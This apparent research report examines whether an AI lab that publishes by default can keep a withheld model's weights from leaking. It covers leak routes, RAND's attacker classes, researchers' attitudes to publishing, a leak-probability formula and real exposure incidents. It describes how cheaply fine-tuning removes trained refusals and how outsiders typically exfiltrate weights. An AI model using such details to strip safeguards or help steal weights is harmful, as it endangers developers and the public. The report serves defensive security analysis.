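# Whether a publish-by-default research culture can keep a withheld model secure

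## What does it mean for a lab that publishes by default to keep a model secure?

After training a model, an artificial intelligence (AI) developer must decide who may have it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of options. At one end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Further along is hosted access, where people use the model on the developer's servers, through an app or their own software, and never receive a copy. At the other end, anyone can download the model's weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model. Whoever has that file can run and alter the model without the developer.

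Some developers publish by default, releasing research, code and often weights unless someone gives a reason to hold them back. This lets researchers who could never afford to train a large model study one and build on it, and lets a hospital run a model on its own machines without sending patient data elsewhere. But several of these developers also say that they would hold back a model that proved too dangerous. Meta, which plans to open the weights of its most advanced model according to Fortune (2026), committed in its *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* to stop developing any model that reached a "critical" level of risk it could not reduce. Only a small number of experts would then have access, behind security protections, as Tom's Guide reported in *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop*. The current version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework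 v2*, keeps the critical threshold. In China, Z.AI, which publishes the weights of its GLM models, has written a similar rule with the social enterprise Concordia AI. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls for suspending release whenever a model crosses a red line for, say, biological or cyber risk.

A withheld model is one whose weights the developer has decided not to release, even if the public can use it through a product. The decision may be temporary. Vetted security partners first tested GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then the developer widened hosted access, and it released the full weights only after the safety evaluations. The model was withheld until then, and the staged release would have achieved little if the weights had leaked during the first week of testing.

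A developer's promise to withhold a model covers only deliberate release, so keeping the model withheld also depends on security that prevents the weights from being stolen or leaked. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) grade the safety policies of twelve AI companies and treat security against theft as a separate item, "containment measures". They found a median score of 18% across all their criteria, and they complain that phrases like "may consider" make it hard to tell what a company would do. Bengio and colleagues add that some developers have made no public commitment on the security of their weights.

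### Why a leak is permanent

When people use a model on the developer's servers, the developer can correct a fault, block an abusive account or switch the model off. The developer can't do any of this to a copy on someone else's computer. Websites that host models can delete a leaked copy, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the file can keep it or repost it elsewhere.

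The safeguards mostly stay behind too. Some, such as filters on what users type and monitoring for suspicious patterns, are separate software that runs on the developer's machines. Others are refusals trained into the model itself. These are copied with the weights, but whoever holds the weights can remove them with a little further training (fine-tuning). *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects the early results. One team undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 70B chat model for under $200 of computing, and another needed only about a hundred training examples for a similar result. Tse and colleagues point out that an attacker doesn't have to write the harmful examples, because the model can produce them when prompted.

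Researchers have tried to make safeguards that survive hostile fine-tuning, with limited success. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of it. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any model's safeguards, so defenders can at most hope to make the job onerous. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it, is more promising. The Singapore document cites a study in which filtering worked more than ten times better than later fixes. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes that result, attributing it to the particular way the researchers represented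 the model as numbers, and reproduces the same apparent resistance with little effort in an unfiltered model.

This dispute probably matters less for a withheld model than it seems. Filtering keeps a capability out of a model, but a developer that withholds a model for safety reasons does so because the model already has the capability.

The only real limit on misuse is that the largest models take a lot of hardware and skill to run and retrain. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the danger at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But one such group can remove the safeguards and repost the modified model, and less skilled users then need only enough hardware to run it.

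### Five ways out

RAND, a US research organisation, listed 38 methods of attack in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from guessed passwords to an armed break-in. A coarser grouping, by how the model gets out, is more useful for judging a lab's habits.

- An insider leaks it. An insider is anyone who already has authorised access; the typical case is an employee or contractor who copies the weights and passes them on for money, under threat or out of conviction. RAND's interviewees disagreed about a good deal, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.
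- A partner leaks it. Outside researchers, customers or suppliers hold a copy on agreed terms and one of them breaks the terms. Meta's LLaMA got out through a recipient in 2023, and Miqu, a model from the French company Mistral, did so in 2024.
- The developer exposes it by accident. Someone sets the permissions on a storage folder wrongly, or forgets a second copy on a less protected machine. No one has to break any defence to profit from such a mistake.
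- An outsider steals it. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, described a typical sequence to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*: an employee opens a message or web page that runs the attacker's code, and the attacker moves from that computer to the company's servers, finds the weights, copies them and sends them out.
- Someone rebuilds it. The file never moves, but another organisation learns enough about how the developer made the model to train an equivalent.

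As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. They evidently do not count LLaMA and Miqu as thefts, since both leaked through people with legitimate copies.

Rebuilding a model depends on know-how, meaning the methods and practical knowledge needed to build one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the study of weights, calls this "algorithmic insights". The term covers model designs, training recipes, ways of cleaning data, techniques for improving a model after its main training, and tricks for running it cheaply. It excludes weights, raw datasets and anything already public. Know-how is much harder to secure than weights. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but a training recipe exists in code, in internal documents and in the memories of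 the people who wrote it. Know-how can also be compact enough to pass on in conversation. Participants in RAND's workshop thought someone could have leaked the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, while chatting at a party.

A rival can also copy some of a model's ability without learning how the developer made it, by asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) cites a US government finding from April 2026 that foreign entities, mainly in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation requires access to the model's answers, so it threatens a withheld model that the public can use through a product far more than one that stays inside the company. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) warned against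 putting too much weight on distillation, because hacking and insiders are separate threats and Chinese laboratories also make advances of their own.

### Keeping the file and keeping the capability

Because others could rebuild a withheld model, "keeping a model secure" can mean two things. The narrower meaning is that the weights never leave the lab. The more demanding one is that nobody else obtains the same capability by any route. Even if a lab never leaks its weights, a competitor could still build a model that poses the same danger.

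No developer can expect to keep a capability exclusive for ever. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, argues that once one developer has shown a capability to be possible, others can reproduce it more and more cheaply as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months. If that rate held, matching a model that took $100 million of computing to train would cost about $12.5 million two years later, even if hardware prices did not fall. Bengio and colleagues put the best downloadable models less than a year behind the best closed ones. The demanding standard is therefore a matter of how long the developer can delay others, not a yes-or-no question like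 the narrow one.

Which standard matters more depends on why the lab is withholding the model. If the lab is worried about a small group that wants help with a weapon, the weights are the main thing to protect, because the group could use them at once but could not train a frontier model even with perfect instructions. If it is worried about a rival state or company with its own data centres, know-how may matter more than any one set of weights, since a better training method improves every later model the rival builds.

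### Secure against whom?

Both standards depend on who the attacker is, and RAND defines five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. OC1 is an amateur, roughly one person with some security knowledge, several days and up to $1,000. OC2 is a capable professional with several weeks and $10,000. OC3 is a team of about ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, and includes the well-known criminal groups. RAND also puts insiders in OC3, because they have less money and skill but begin with access, and defending against them costs about as much. A lab whose defences can stop only OC1 and OC2 attackers therefore lacks adequate protection against its own staff. OC4 is about a hundred specialists working for a year with $10 million and the backing of a state, and the leading cyber powers can each run more than a hundred such operations a year. OC5 is about a thousand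 people working for years with up to $1 billion, which the most capable states reserve for a handful of top priorities. The experts RAND consulted agreed much more about the first three classes than about the last two. Nevo recalled some who thought standard industry practice would stop even the best state operations and others who thought nothing physically possible would. Nevo considers the first view refuted by past breaches and the second somewhat overstated.

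### The case against open habits, and the reply

Critics of AI companies' security have pointed to four habits that seem likely to be strongest in a lab that publishes by default.

- Researchers who expect to publish find secrecy unnatural: Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recalls in Situational Awareness that it ran against the instincts of nuclear physicists in 1939 and 1940, and complains that AI researchers now chatter about their work at San Francisco parties.
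- Broad internal access multiplies the chances of a leak: Nevo calculated that if fifty people can copy the weights, and the developer is 98% sure of each one, the chance that at least one of them leaks is still almost two in three.
- Outside collaboration adds organisations that the developer does not control: Nevo's lesson from past attacks on suppliers is that everyone with access to a company's systems needs the same security as the company.
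- High staff turnover carries know-how out of the door: Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list former employees among the risks that even an OC1 attacker could exploit.

None of these people was writing about open labs in particular. Aschenbrenner was criticizing the leading American companies, which by his own account had already stopped publishing their advances. The four claims count against publishing by default only if labs that do it have more of each habit and keep those habits when handling a model they have decided to withhold.

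The opposing view is that the safety of one file depends on the controls around that file, and hardly at all on how the rest of the organisation behaves. Most of the support for this view comes from RAND's 2024 study. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so an unauthorised copy is relatively easy to notice or block. Most people who work with a model also don't need to read its weights, because they can send it inputs and get outputs back through an interface designed to make copying difficult. On this view, a lab could let hundreds of researchers use a withheld model while very few could copy it, and those researchers could still publish everything else. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explicitly allow that an organisation might reasonably protect its weights against OC4 attackers and its know-how only against OC2. Even Aschenbrenner thinks secrets can be protected, since perhaps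 only dozens of people at a lab need the details of any one breakthrough, and trading firms manage to keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Controls around a file can at best keep the weights from leaking. Researchers who talk or leave mostly put know-how at risk, which could let others reproduce the capability. The two sides disagree directly about the people who run the controls. Someone has to decide who may copy the weights, refuse the colleague who asks for an exception and notice the forgotten second copy, and in a publish-by-default lab that person has usually worked on sharing research rather than restricting it.

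## Do researchers who expect to publish resist or leak when a model is withheld?

Researchers who expect to publish may leak a withheld model because they disagree with the decision to withhold it, a motive separate from money or blackmail. People who care about publishing choose employers that allow it, so a publish-by-default lab ends up with many of them. Withholding a model breaks an expectation that was part of why they joined, and some will disagree with the decision. At a large lab, somebody will disagree with any release policy. Most of those who disagree will probably grumble and comply, but a few may resign, slip material past the publication review, or copy the weights and post them.

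The evidence that researchers value publishing, and resent losing it, is fairly good. There is almost no evidence that the resentment leads to leaks.

### What researchers give up in order to publish

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern estimated how much salary scientists give up for the freedom to publish. He studied postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers, and compared the offers each person received. This avoided a problem with comparing salaries across firms, which is that firms that allow publishing may also hire better scientists, who can earn more anywhere. Offers that came with freedom to publish paid roughly a quarter less.

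That is an average, and researchers vary widely. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in industrial jobs that differed only in their publishing rules. The difference between a person's answers is the price they put on publishing. A significant share cared little about publishing, and some seemed to find it a burden. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) extended the work to more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates. Over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give up publishing for no extra pay, while some others would not give it up for virtually any salary.

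A company that wants secrecy could try to hire only people who don't mind it, but abler scientists tend to care more about publishing, so Sauermann and Roach warn that such a company may end up with a weaker workforce. *A taste for science* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) found that PhD students who prefer industry have a weaker "taste for science" than those who prefer academia, so an ordinary company starts with recruits who tolerate secrecy fairly well. A lab that advertises freedom to publish competes for people who would otherwise have stayed in universities, so it probably gets more recruits who would not give up publishing for any salary.

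How researchers respond when a model is withheld depends at least as much on why they want to publish as on how strongly they want to. Some want recognition from their peers or a better next job, while others want to contribute to science or society. A researcher who publishes for recognition gains nothing from an anonymous leak, and claiming credit for one would probably end their career, so they are more likely to complain or leave than to leak. Leaking the model would satisfy only someone who values disclosure for its own sake. Figures on how much scientists like publishing therefore overstate the number of potential leakers, perhaps by a lot.

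### Papers matter more to them than weights

Machine-learning researchers also distinguish between publishing a method and releasing a model. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues contacted 3,030 people with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's leading conferences, in September and October 2019, and 524 answered at least part of the survey. Each respondent rated how openly researchers should share three of seven items, chosen at random from a list that included code, training data and the trained model. Of those asked about a high-level description of the methods, 84% chose the top of the scale, "it must be shared every time". Only 22% chose it for the trained model, the lowest figure for any item. Respondents typically thought researchers should be encouraged, but not required, to share code, data and models.

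Most respondents also accepted some control over publication. Zhang and colleagues asked whether research institutions should practise pre-publication review, meaning a serious and informed discussion of the work's ethical implications. Twenty per cent agreed strongly and another 39% agreed somewhat. People who knew more about AI safety, or who thought it deserved a higher priority, were more likely to agree. Researchers in industry and universities did not differ significantly in their views on sharing. However, each person rated only three items, so at most about 225 people rated any one item, and the survey could easily have missed a modest difference.

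These numbers are encouraging for a lab that wants to publish its papers and withhold one model. But one person is enough to leak a file, so the most extreme attitudes matter more than the average one. If the 22% held in a team of fifty, eleven members would think that trained models must always be shared. Few of the eleven, if any, would break the law over it. The question was also about research in general, and was asked when hardly any trained model could do serious harm. Some of the eleven would surely make an exception for a model their employer had found dangerous.

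The same survey gives some evidence of how researchers might act if they disagreed with their employer, although it asked about weapons. Of the respondents, 31% said they would resign or threaten to if their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25% said they would speak out in the media or online. Of those who opposed other researchers working on such weapons, fewer than 1% said they would do nothing. People don't always do what they tell a survey they would, but in 2018 some 3,000 Google employees did petition against Project Maven, a military contract for analysing images, and Google chose not to renew it. These are all open forms of protest, and someone who thinks that resigning or petitioning might work has less reason to leak in secret.

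Newer surveys confirm that researchers still favour openness in peer review and publishing. In *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), over 90% of respondents wanted at least some openness in peer review. Their support depended on what would become public, and only about 27% wanted conferences to release all rejected manuscripts. *The State of Open Data 2025*, which surveyed more than 4,700 researchers in 151 countries and all fields, found 88% in favour of open-access publishing. Neither survey shows how many researchers today would insist on releasing the weights of a frontier model. The 2019 figures are still the best available on that question, though they are now old.

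### What happened when two labs tightened their rules

Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR) was for years among the most open of the large industrial labs. It developed PyTorch, the software many researchers use to build their models, and Meta's Llama models also came out of it. In autumn 2025, during a wider reorganisation of its AI work, Meta told FAIR that its research would need additional review before publication. Six people familiar with the matter told The Information that some members saw this as a new limit on their freedom. Two of them said that Yann LeCun, who co-founded FAIR in 2013, had wondered aloud to colleagues in September whether he should quit as its chief scientist. A Meta spokesperson quoted in Heise's *FAIR* replied that "we have not prevented researchers from publishing".

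LeCun did leave Meta at the end of 2025, but the review doesn't fully explain his departure. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* attributes his thoughts of stepping down partly to the appointment of Shengjia Zhao as chief scientist of Meta's new superintelligence labs. LeCun had also openly rejected large language models, which Meta was betting on, and he later founded a company to pursue the alternative he favoured.

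Google DeepMind's new rules were stricter. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had added layers of vetting. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) attributes the story to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Generative AI papers that the lab considered strategically sensitive now had to wait six months before publication. Staff found it especially hard to publish work that might expose weaknesses in Google's products or give away a commercially valuable technique. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* repeats one current researcher's complaint that they could not imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer paper for general use today. DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing.

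Many researchers have left DeepMind since, and some observers blame the rules. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports data from the firm Zeki showing that in the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve research and advanced-engineering staff for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules.

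It is hard to infer a cause from that coincidence. The ratio also falls when a company hires less, so it doesn't measure how many people quit. The five current and former employees who spoke to Nolan blamed a mix of cash-heavy offers from rivals, the appeal of shares in companies about to go public, frustration over Google's place in the AI race and falling morale. Fortune (2026) adds delayed models and a public fight between the company and its staff over defence contracts.

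Where people went is better evidence of why they left. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki compiled its figures, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI. Neither lab is known for publishing its best methods or releasing the weights of its leading models, so both would be odd choices for someone who left mainly for the freedom to publish. Anthropic also had the highest ratio of hires to departures among the labs Nolan compares, at 22 to 1 in 2025. Evidently a closed lab can attract and keep excellent researchers, at least when it is growing fast and pays well.

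A former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, then found that Google wanted them to build products. On this account, they resent the change in their job more than the secrecy itself. Researchers who join a lab that has never published much would not have the same grievance.

Staff at both labs complained, and some at DeepMind probably left partly because of the rules. None of these reports describes anyone publishing in defiance of a review or releasing a model. Insiders did disclose the new policies to journalists, quite possibly in breach of their employers' confidentiality rules. This is some evidence that people will break a small rule when they think a larger one is unjust. But telling a reporter about an embargo is very different from posting a model's weights, because it doesn't help a rival build anything and the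 public arguably has an interest in knowing.

### Publishing in haste

The habit of publishing can also lead researchers to release a model when nobody objects to withholding it. In April 2024 a Microsoft research group in Beijing posted the weights of WizardLM-2, a language model that it described as competitive with the best closed ones, and took them down within hours. According to a report by The Information, reproduced in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024), Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board to approve any model before publication. The team had skipped the board's test of whether the model could carry out harmful tasks, such as creating violent content.

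404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* found that several people had downloaded the model in the few hours before Microsoft withdrew it and uploaded it again elsewhere. OctoAI, which ran models for paying customers, had already put it on its own servers and kept offering it after the withdrawal. One of the copies is still public, and in 2026 its Hugging Face page, *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month.

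The harm in this case was probably slight. WizardLM-2 was a further-trained version of Mixtral-8x22B, which Mistral had already released, so the public could have made most of what Microsoft released by mistake. But the same mistake could also have released a model with a dangerous capability, because a lab can't use a test to decide whether to withhold a model if it runs the test after the release.

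The researchers do not seem to have been defying anyone. In an apology posted on Hugging Face, they explained that they had not released a model for months and did not know the new release process, which required toxicity testing for every new model. Their conduct with an earlier model, WizardLM 13B, supports this, because they followed a restriction they knew about. Microsoft had tightened its policy on open releases, and when users asked for the model's training data, the team replied on Hugging Face's *WizardLM 13B V1.2* page that it had worked hard to get the weights out first, that the legal department still had the data, and that its researchers had no authority to release it without permission.

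That makes the case more worrying in one respect, because neither hiring people with the right attitude nor lecturing them about loyalty would have prevented the accident. The team was used to posting its models, and it followed its old routine after the rule had changed. A publish-by-default lab that withholds a model for the first time will be in much the same position. Closed labs make mistakes too, but their researchers don't routinely post weights on a public website.

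### Has anyone leaked a withheld model on principle?

There appears to be no documented case of a lab's own employee releasing withheld weights out of a belief in openness. LLaMA and Miqu both leaked through outside recipients. This is only limited reassurance, because few open labs have ever withheld a model because they thought it dangerous, so such a leak has had few chances to happen. An anonymous leaker also need not explain their motive.

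FAIR and DeepMind are not good tests of that situation either, because both tightened their rules largely to stop competitors from benefiting from their research. Researchers can easily resent giving up a paper to protect their employer's market share, but many would agree with withholding a model because it could help someone build a weapon. The 59% who supported pre-publication review in 2019 were asked about possible harm, not commercial advantage.

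Recent dissenters at closed labs mostly want more caution. *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (The News International, November 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their newest internal models could be safely released. Fortune (2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher had resigned, and that he warned that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and said that more senior employees are more concerned. People with these views are unlikely to leak a model's weights in order to make it available to everyone. They might well disclose other things, such as evidence that a company is taking risks it has not admitted to. The Anthropic researcher expressed his disagreement by resigning and speaking publicly.

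Open labs can't count on the same support. They tend to attract people who think that the dangers of AI are exaggerated, or that concentrating AI in a few companies is the greater danger. A researcher with that view may suspect that a model described as too dangerous to release is really being withheld because it is too valuable to give away, especially if the company has just restricted publication for commercial reasons. This suggests that the risk of resistance or leaks depends heavily on whether staff believe the stated reason. A lab could reduce that risk by showing sceptical researchers the evidence behind the decision. A detailed account of how a model helps with a weapon should itself be kept secret, but a summary of the test results would often be enough.

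Defenders of open labs have a more general reply: researchers who can publish most of their work feel less urge to leak the rest. A researcher who publishes nine projects out of ten still gets the recognition, the career and most of the satisfaction of contributing to science. In a lab that publishes nothing, a researcher who wants to publish is frustrated about every project. The wage studies give this reply some support, since they suggest that many scientists value publishing as a means to something else, which nine papers would supply almost as well as ten. The WizardLM team's behaviour fits too. It could release the weights, which mattered most to its users, and it waited for permission to release the training data.

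The reply works less well for the people who matter most, those who believe on principle that powerful models should belong to everybody. They don't care about the nine papers because they object to withholding this model, and they object more strongly the more capable it is. A generally open culture might even strengthen the objection, because a withheld model stands out as a betrayal of the lab's principles in a way it wouldn't at a company that keeps everything secret. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Being able to publish other work probably removes most of the ordinary resentment but does little about the rare convinced believer, and a single such person could leak the model.

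A lab can keep the decision to withhold a model from looking like a broken promise by stating from the start, in its job offers and published policy, that it will hold back some models and on what grounds. People who could never accept that can work elsewhere. This doesn't help with staff who joined under older terms, which was the problem at DeepMind, and someone firmly committed to open publication may take the job anyway. To stop that person from leaking the model, the lab has to rely on making the file difficult to copy.

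## How much risk do broad internal access and shared publishing tools add?

A file is easier to steal when more people have permission to copy it. In Sella Nevo's example, fifty employees can copy the weights and each has a 98% chance of not leaking them, so the chance that nobody leaks is 0.98^50, or about 36%. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo doubted that any chief executive could honestly be 98% sure of each of fifty people when the file is worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

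If n people can copy the weights and each has a probability p of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| People who can copy the weights (n) | p = 0.1% | p = 0.5% | p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 50 | 5% | 22% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 92% | over 99.9% |

When the chance of a leak is small, it is close to the number of people with access (n) times each person's chance of leaking (p), so halving n helps about as much as halving p. When the chance of a leak is large, modest cuts in access barely reduce it. At p = 2%, going from 500 people to 250 only lowers it to 99.4%. A lab that starts with very broad access may have to cut it drastically to benefit much.

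The lab directly controls n, the number of people who can copy the model, because it can remove someone's access in an afternoon. It has much less control over p, the chance that any one of them leaks it, which depends on people's convictions, debts and grievances. A single event can also raise p for everyone at once. Suppose 500 people can copy a model, each with p = 0.1%, and the lab then announces that it will withhold the model for reasons that many of them don't believe. If p rises to 0.5%, a change no manager would notice in any individual, the chance of a leak goes from 39% to 92%. With ten people, the same rise in p takes the chance from 1% to 5%. Resentment about unpublished work therefore matters much more in a lab where hundreds of people can copy the file.

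The risk also depends on the length of time, which Nevo's example doesn't specify. If p = 0.1% is the risk per person per year, the chance of a leak among 500 people is 78% over three years but only about 4% over four weeks. A lab that withholds a model briefly, while partners test it before release, can therefore tolerate much broader access than one that plans to withhold it permanently.

### What the formula leaves out

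The formula treats people's decisions as independent, but colleagues read the same announcements and talk to each other, so their decisions are correlated. For a given average p, this correlation makes at least one leak less likely. Suppose that p is 0.1% for each of 500 people in nine years out of ten, and that a bitter dispute raises it to 2% in the tenth. The average is 0.29%, for which the formula gives a 77% chance of a leak in any one year. The correct figure is 45%, because the dispute produces about ten would-be leakers in the same year, when one would be enough. This should not reassure a lab that withholds a model much, since the decision to withhold may be what starts the dispute.

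Someone who wants to leak the weights also has to succeed. If controls on copying stop nine attempts in ten, the effective p in Nevo's example falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the chance of a leak falls from 64% to just under 10%. Cutting access from fifty people to five would reduce the chance about as much. But the attempts aren't independent either, because an unmonitored backup of the weights would help everyone who knew about it.

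The biggest problem is that nobody has measured p, so its value is a guess. Nevo called the estimate simplistic. With several hundred people and p = 2%, a leak would be almost certain at every leading lab, yet there is no publicly known case of a lab's own staff leaking a frontier model's weights. So 2% is probably too high for leaks that become public, although a secret sale to a government might never be discovered. But people usually think of p as the chance of betrayal, which leaves out loyal employees who misplace a copy or lose control of a laptop to a hacker. I would trust the formula for comparing access arrangements, but hardly at all for predicting a leak.

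### Using a model without being able to copy it

Nevo described access as a painful trade-off, because labs need hundreds of developers, infrastructure staff and interpretability researchers (who study a model's internal workings) to work with the weights. Nevo also described several ways a lab can let most of these people use the model without giving them the ability to copy it.

The simplest option is to let people run only approved programs on the server that holds the weights. Security specialists check that nobody can use these programs to extract the weights. One such program would send the model questions and return its answers, and Nevo imagined a lab offering its researchers fifty others. Approved programs would cover much of what a lab needs to do with a model it suspects is dangerous, such as testing what information the model can provide and how easily a user can get around its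 refusals. Fine-tuning could work the same way if the retrained copy stayed on the server. Some lab employees complained about this option to RAND's interviewers because researchers like to write their own code.

A lab can also let researchers run any code they like but limit how fast results come out. Nevo suggested 100 bits per second, arguing that people can't take in information faster than that. One terabyte is eight trillion bits, so extracting a one-terabyte model at that rate would take one person about 2,500 years, or 500 employees working together about five. Models compressed to a quarter of their size still work reasonably well, so a thief might not need every bit, but one person would still need more than 600 years. The limit is inconvenient for researchers. For example, a chart sent as a picture uses far too many bits, so the lab has to build tools that send only the numbers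 and draw the chart on the researcher's own computer.

Some work may need free access to large parts of the weights. Nevo gave certain kinds of interpretability research as an example, while noting that people dispute this. Those researchers could work in a secure room on an isolated network and take no data out. The engineers who store and move the weights also need more than an ordinary user's access, but there should be far fewer of them than researchers.

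Hardware may reduce the number further. In confidential computing, the weights stay encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, which runs only code that an authorised person has signed. Nevo found unusually broad enthusiasm for this across the industry in 2024, when the first suitable AI chips had just appeared. The lab must still trust the people who set up the system and sign the code.

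Permission to use a model carries some risk of its own. Someone inside the company network can probably ask the model far more questions than a member of the public, with less monitoring, which makes distillation easier. An employee could also ask a withheld model for help with the harmful tasks that led the lab to withhold it. Both risks are reasons to log and limit internal use, but one employee getting a dangerous answer is a much smaller problem than the weights becoming public.

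### How many people have access in practice?

Of the well-known claims about broad access, only Nevo's includes a number for how many people can access model weights. According to Nevo, even the labs that took security most seriously still gave hundreds of people access in 2024. He named no lab, and he was describing leading developers in general rather than those that publish most.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee of one of the leading labs, gave a larger figure in Situational Awareness in 2024. He wrote that thousands of people across those labs could reach the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers. His figure is a total for several companies and concerns access to know-how, so it doesn't mean that thousands of people could copy a model. Gladstone AI, a US consultancy that interviewed lab staff for a report to the State Department, said in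 2024 that many technical employees privately thought their labs could not withstand a sustained theft campaign by a sophisticated attacker. That concern included theft of models, but the interviews were anonymous, and they reflect staff opinions of the labs' defences rather than the number of people with access.

In the best-known case of an employee exploiting broad access, Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents in 2021 and gave them to regulators and the press. She did much of the copying by photographing her screen. Employees across the company could read many of the documents on its internal social network, whether or not their work required it. Facebook responded by making some discussion groups on safety and elections private, which is a limited form of need-to-know access.

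Haugen's method would work well for a training recipe but not for weights. A photograph of a full screen captures a few thousand characters, so copying a terabyte that way would take hundreds of millions of photographs. Broad access also has benefits. In Haugen's case, it let the public learn about harms that the company had studied but not disclosed. A lab that restricts its weights does not need to restrict the documents in which staff raise concerns about the model.

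Attaullah Baig, a former security manager at Meta's WhatsApp, sued in 2025. CyberScoop's *Former WhatsApp security manager sues company for privacy violations, professional retaliation* reports his allegation that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' personal information and could take it without leaving a trace. Meta and WhatsApp denied firing him for raising security problems, and a WhatsApp executive called his claims distorted. In March 2026 a judge dismissed the suit but left him able to refile. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026) reports the judge's finding that Baig had not adequately alleged that he had reported violations of securities rules. The ruling doesn't settle whether the engineers had the access he described, and either answer would reveal little about who could copy Meta's models.

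None of this shows that open labs give more people access than closed ones. Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former security chief, told the US Senate in 2022 that employees there had too much access to too much data, according to CyberScoop, and Twitter was not a publish-by-default research lab. Broad access seems to be common at software companies that grow quickly. One good reason to expect broader access to the weights at an open lab is that people have little incentive to guard a file they plan to post next month. If the lab then decides to withhold the model, n includes everyone who could have copied it since training began.

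### When publishing tools expose private files

People at an open lab regularly move files from private storage to public websites, and a mistake can expose files nobody meant to release. In 2020 Microsoft researchers posted a link on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that others could download AI models and training data. The link should have opened only those files, but it opened the whole storage account. In June 2023 the cloud-security company Wiz found 38 terabytes of private data there, including backups of two employees' computers, passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages, as described in its report *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*.

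The link had been public for almost three years. It was due to expire in October 2021, but the day after it was due to lapse, its expiry date was changed to 2051. It also let anyone alter or delete the files, so an attacker could have put malicious code in the models Microsoft was offering to the public. An administrator who inspected the account would have thought it was private, because the system kept no central record of such links.

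Microsoft (2023) disabled the link two days after Wiz reported it, and said the mistake had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. Its own scanner had found the link earlier, but Microsoft had wrongly marked the finding as a false alarm. Neither company mentions withheld model weights among the files. But 38 terabytes could hold several large models, and anyone with the link could have downloaded a withheld model if the account had contained one.

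The case also weakens the argument that weights are safe because they are so large. A transfer of several terabytes looks suspicious at a company that never sends out such large files, but it may look like an ordinary release at a lab that often uploads models. The lab can still detect an unauthorised transfer, but it has to check which file is leaving and where it is going.

Access tokens create a similar risk. A token is a string of characters that works like a password for software, and programmers sometimes leave one in published code. *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) describes a search for tokens to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, which also stores private ones. The researchers found 1,681 working tokens in public places, with access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google. Some tokens allowed changes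 as well as downloads. To demonstrate this, the researchers created an empty test model in the account from which Meta distributed Llama 2.

Control of Meta's account mainly endangered people who downloaded its models, since an attacker could have replaced the models with altered versions. The greater threat to secrecy was that the tokens gave access to more than ten thousand private models, and the researchers downloaded one of Microsoft's to prove it. Lanyado doesn't say how capable these models were, and many private models are just unfinished or uninteresting. Still, a careless upload was enough to expose weights that their owners had not released. Meta, Microsoft and Google revoked their tokens on the day they heard about them.

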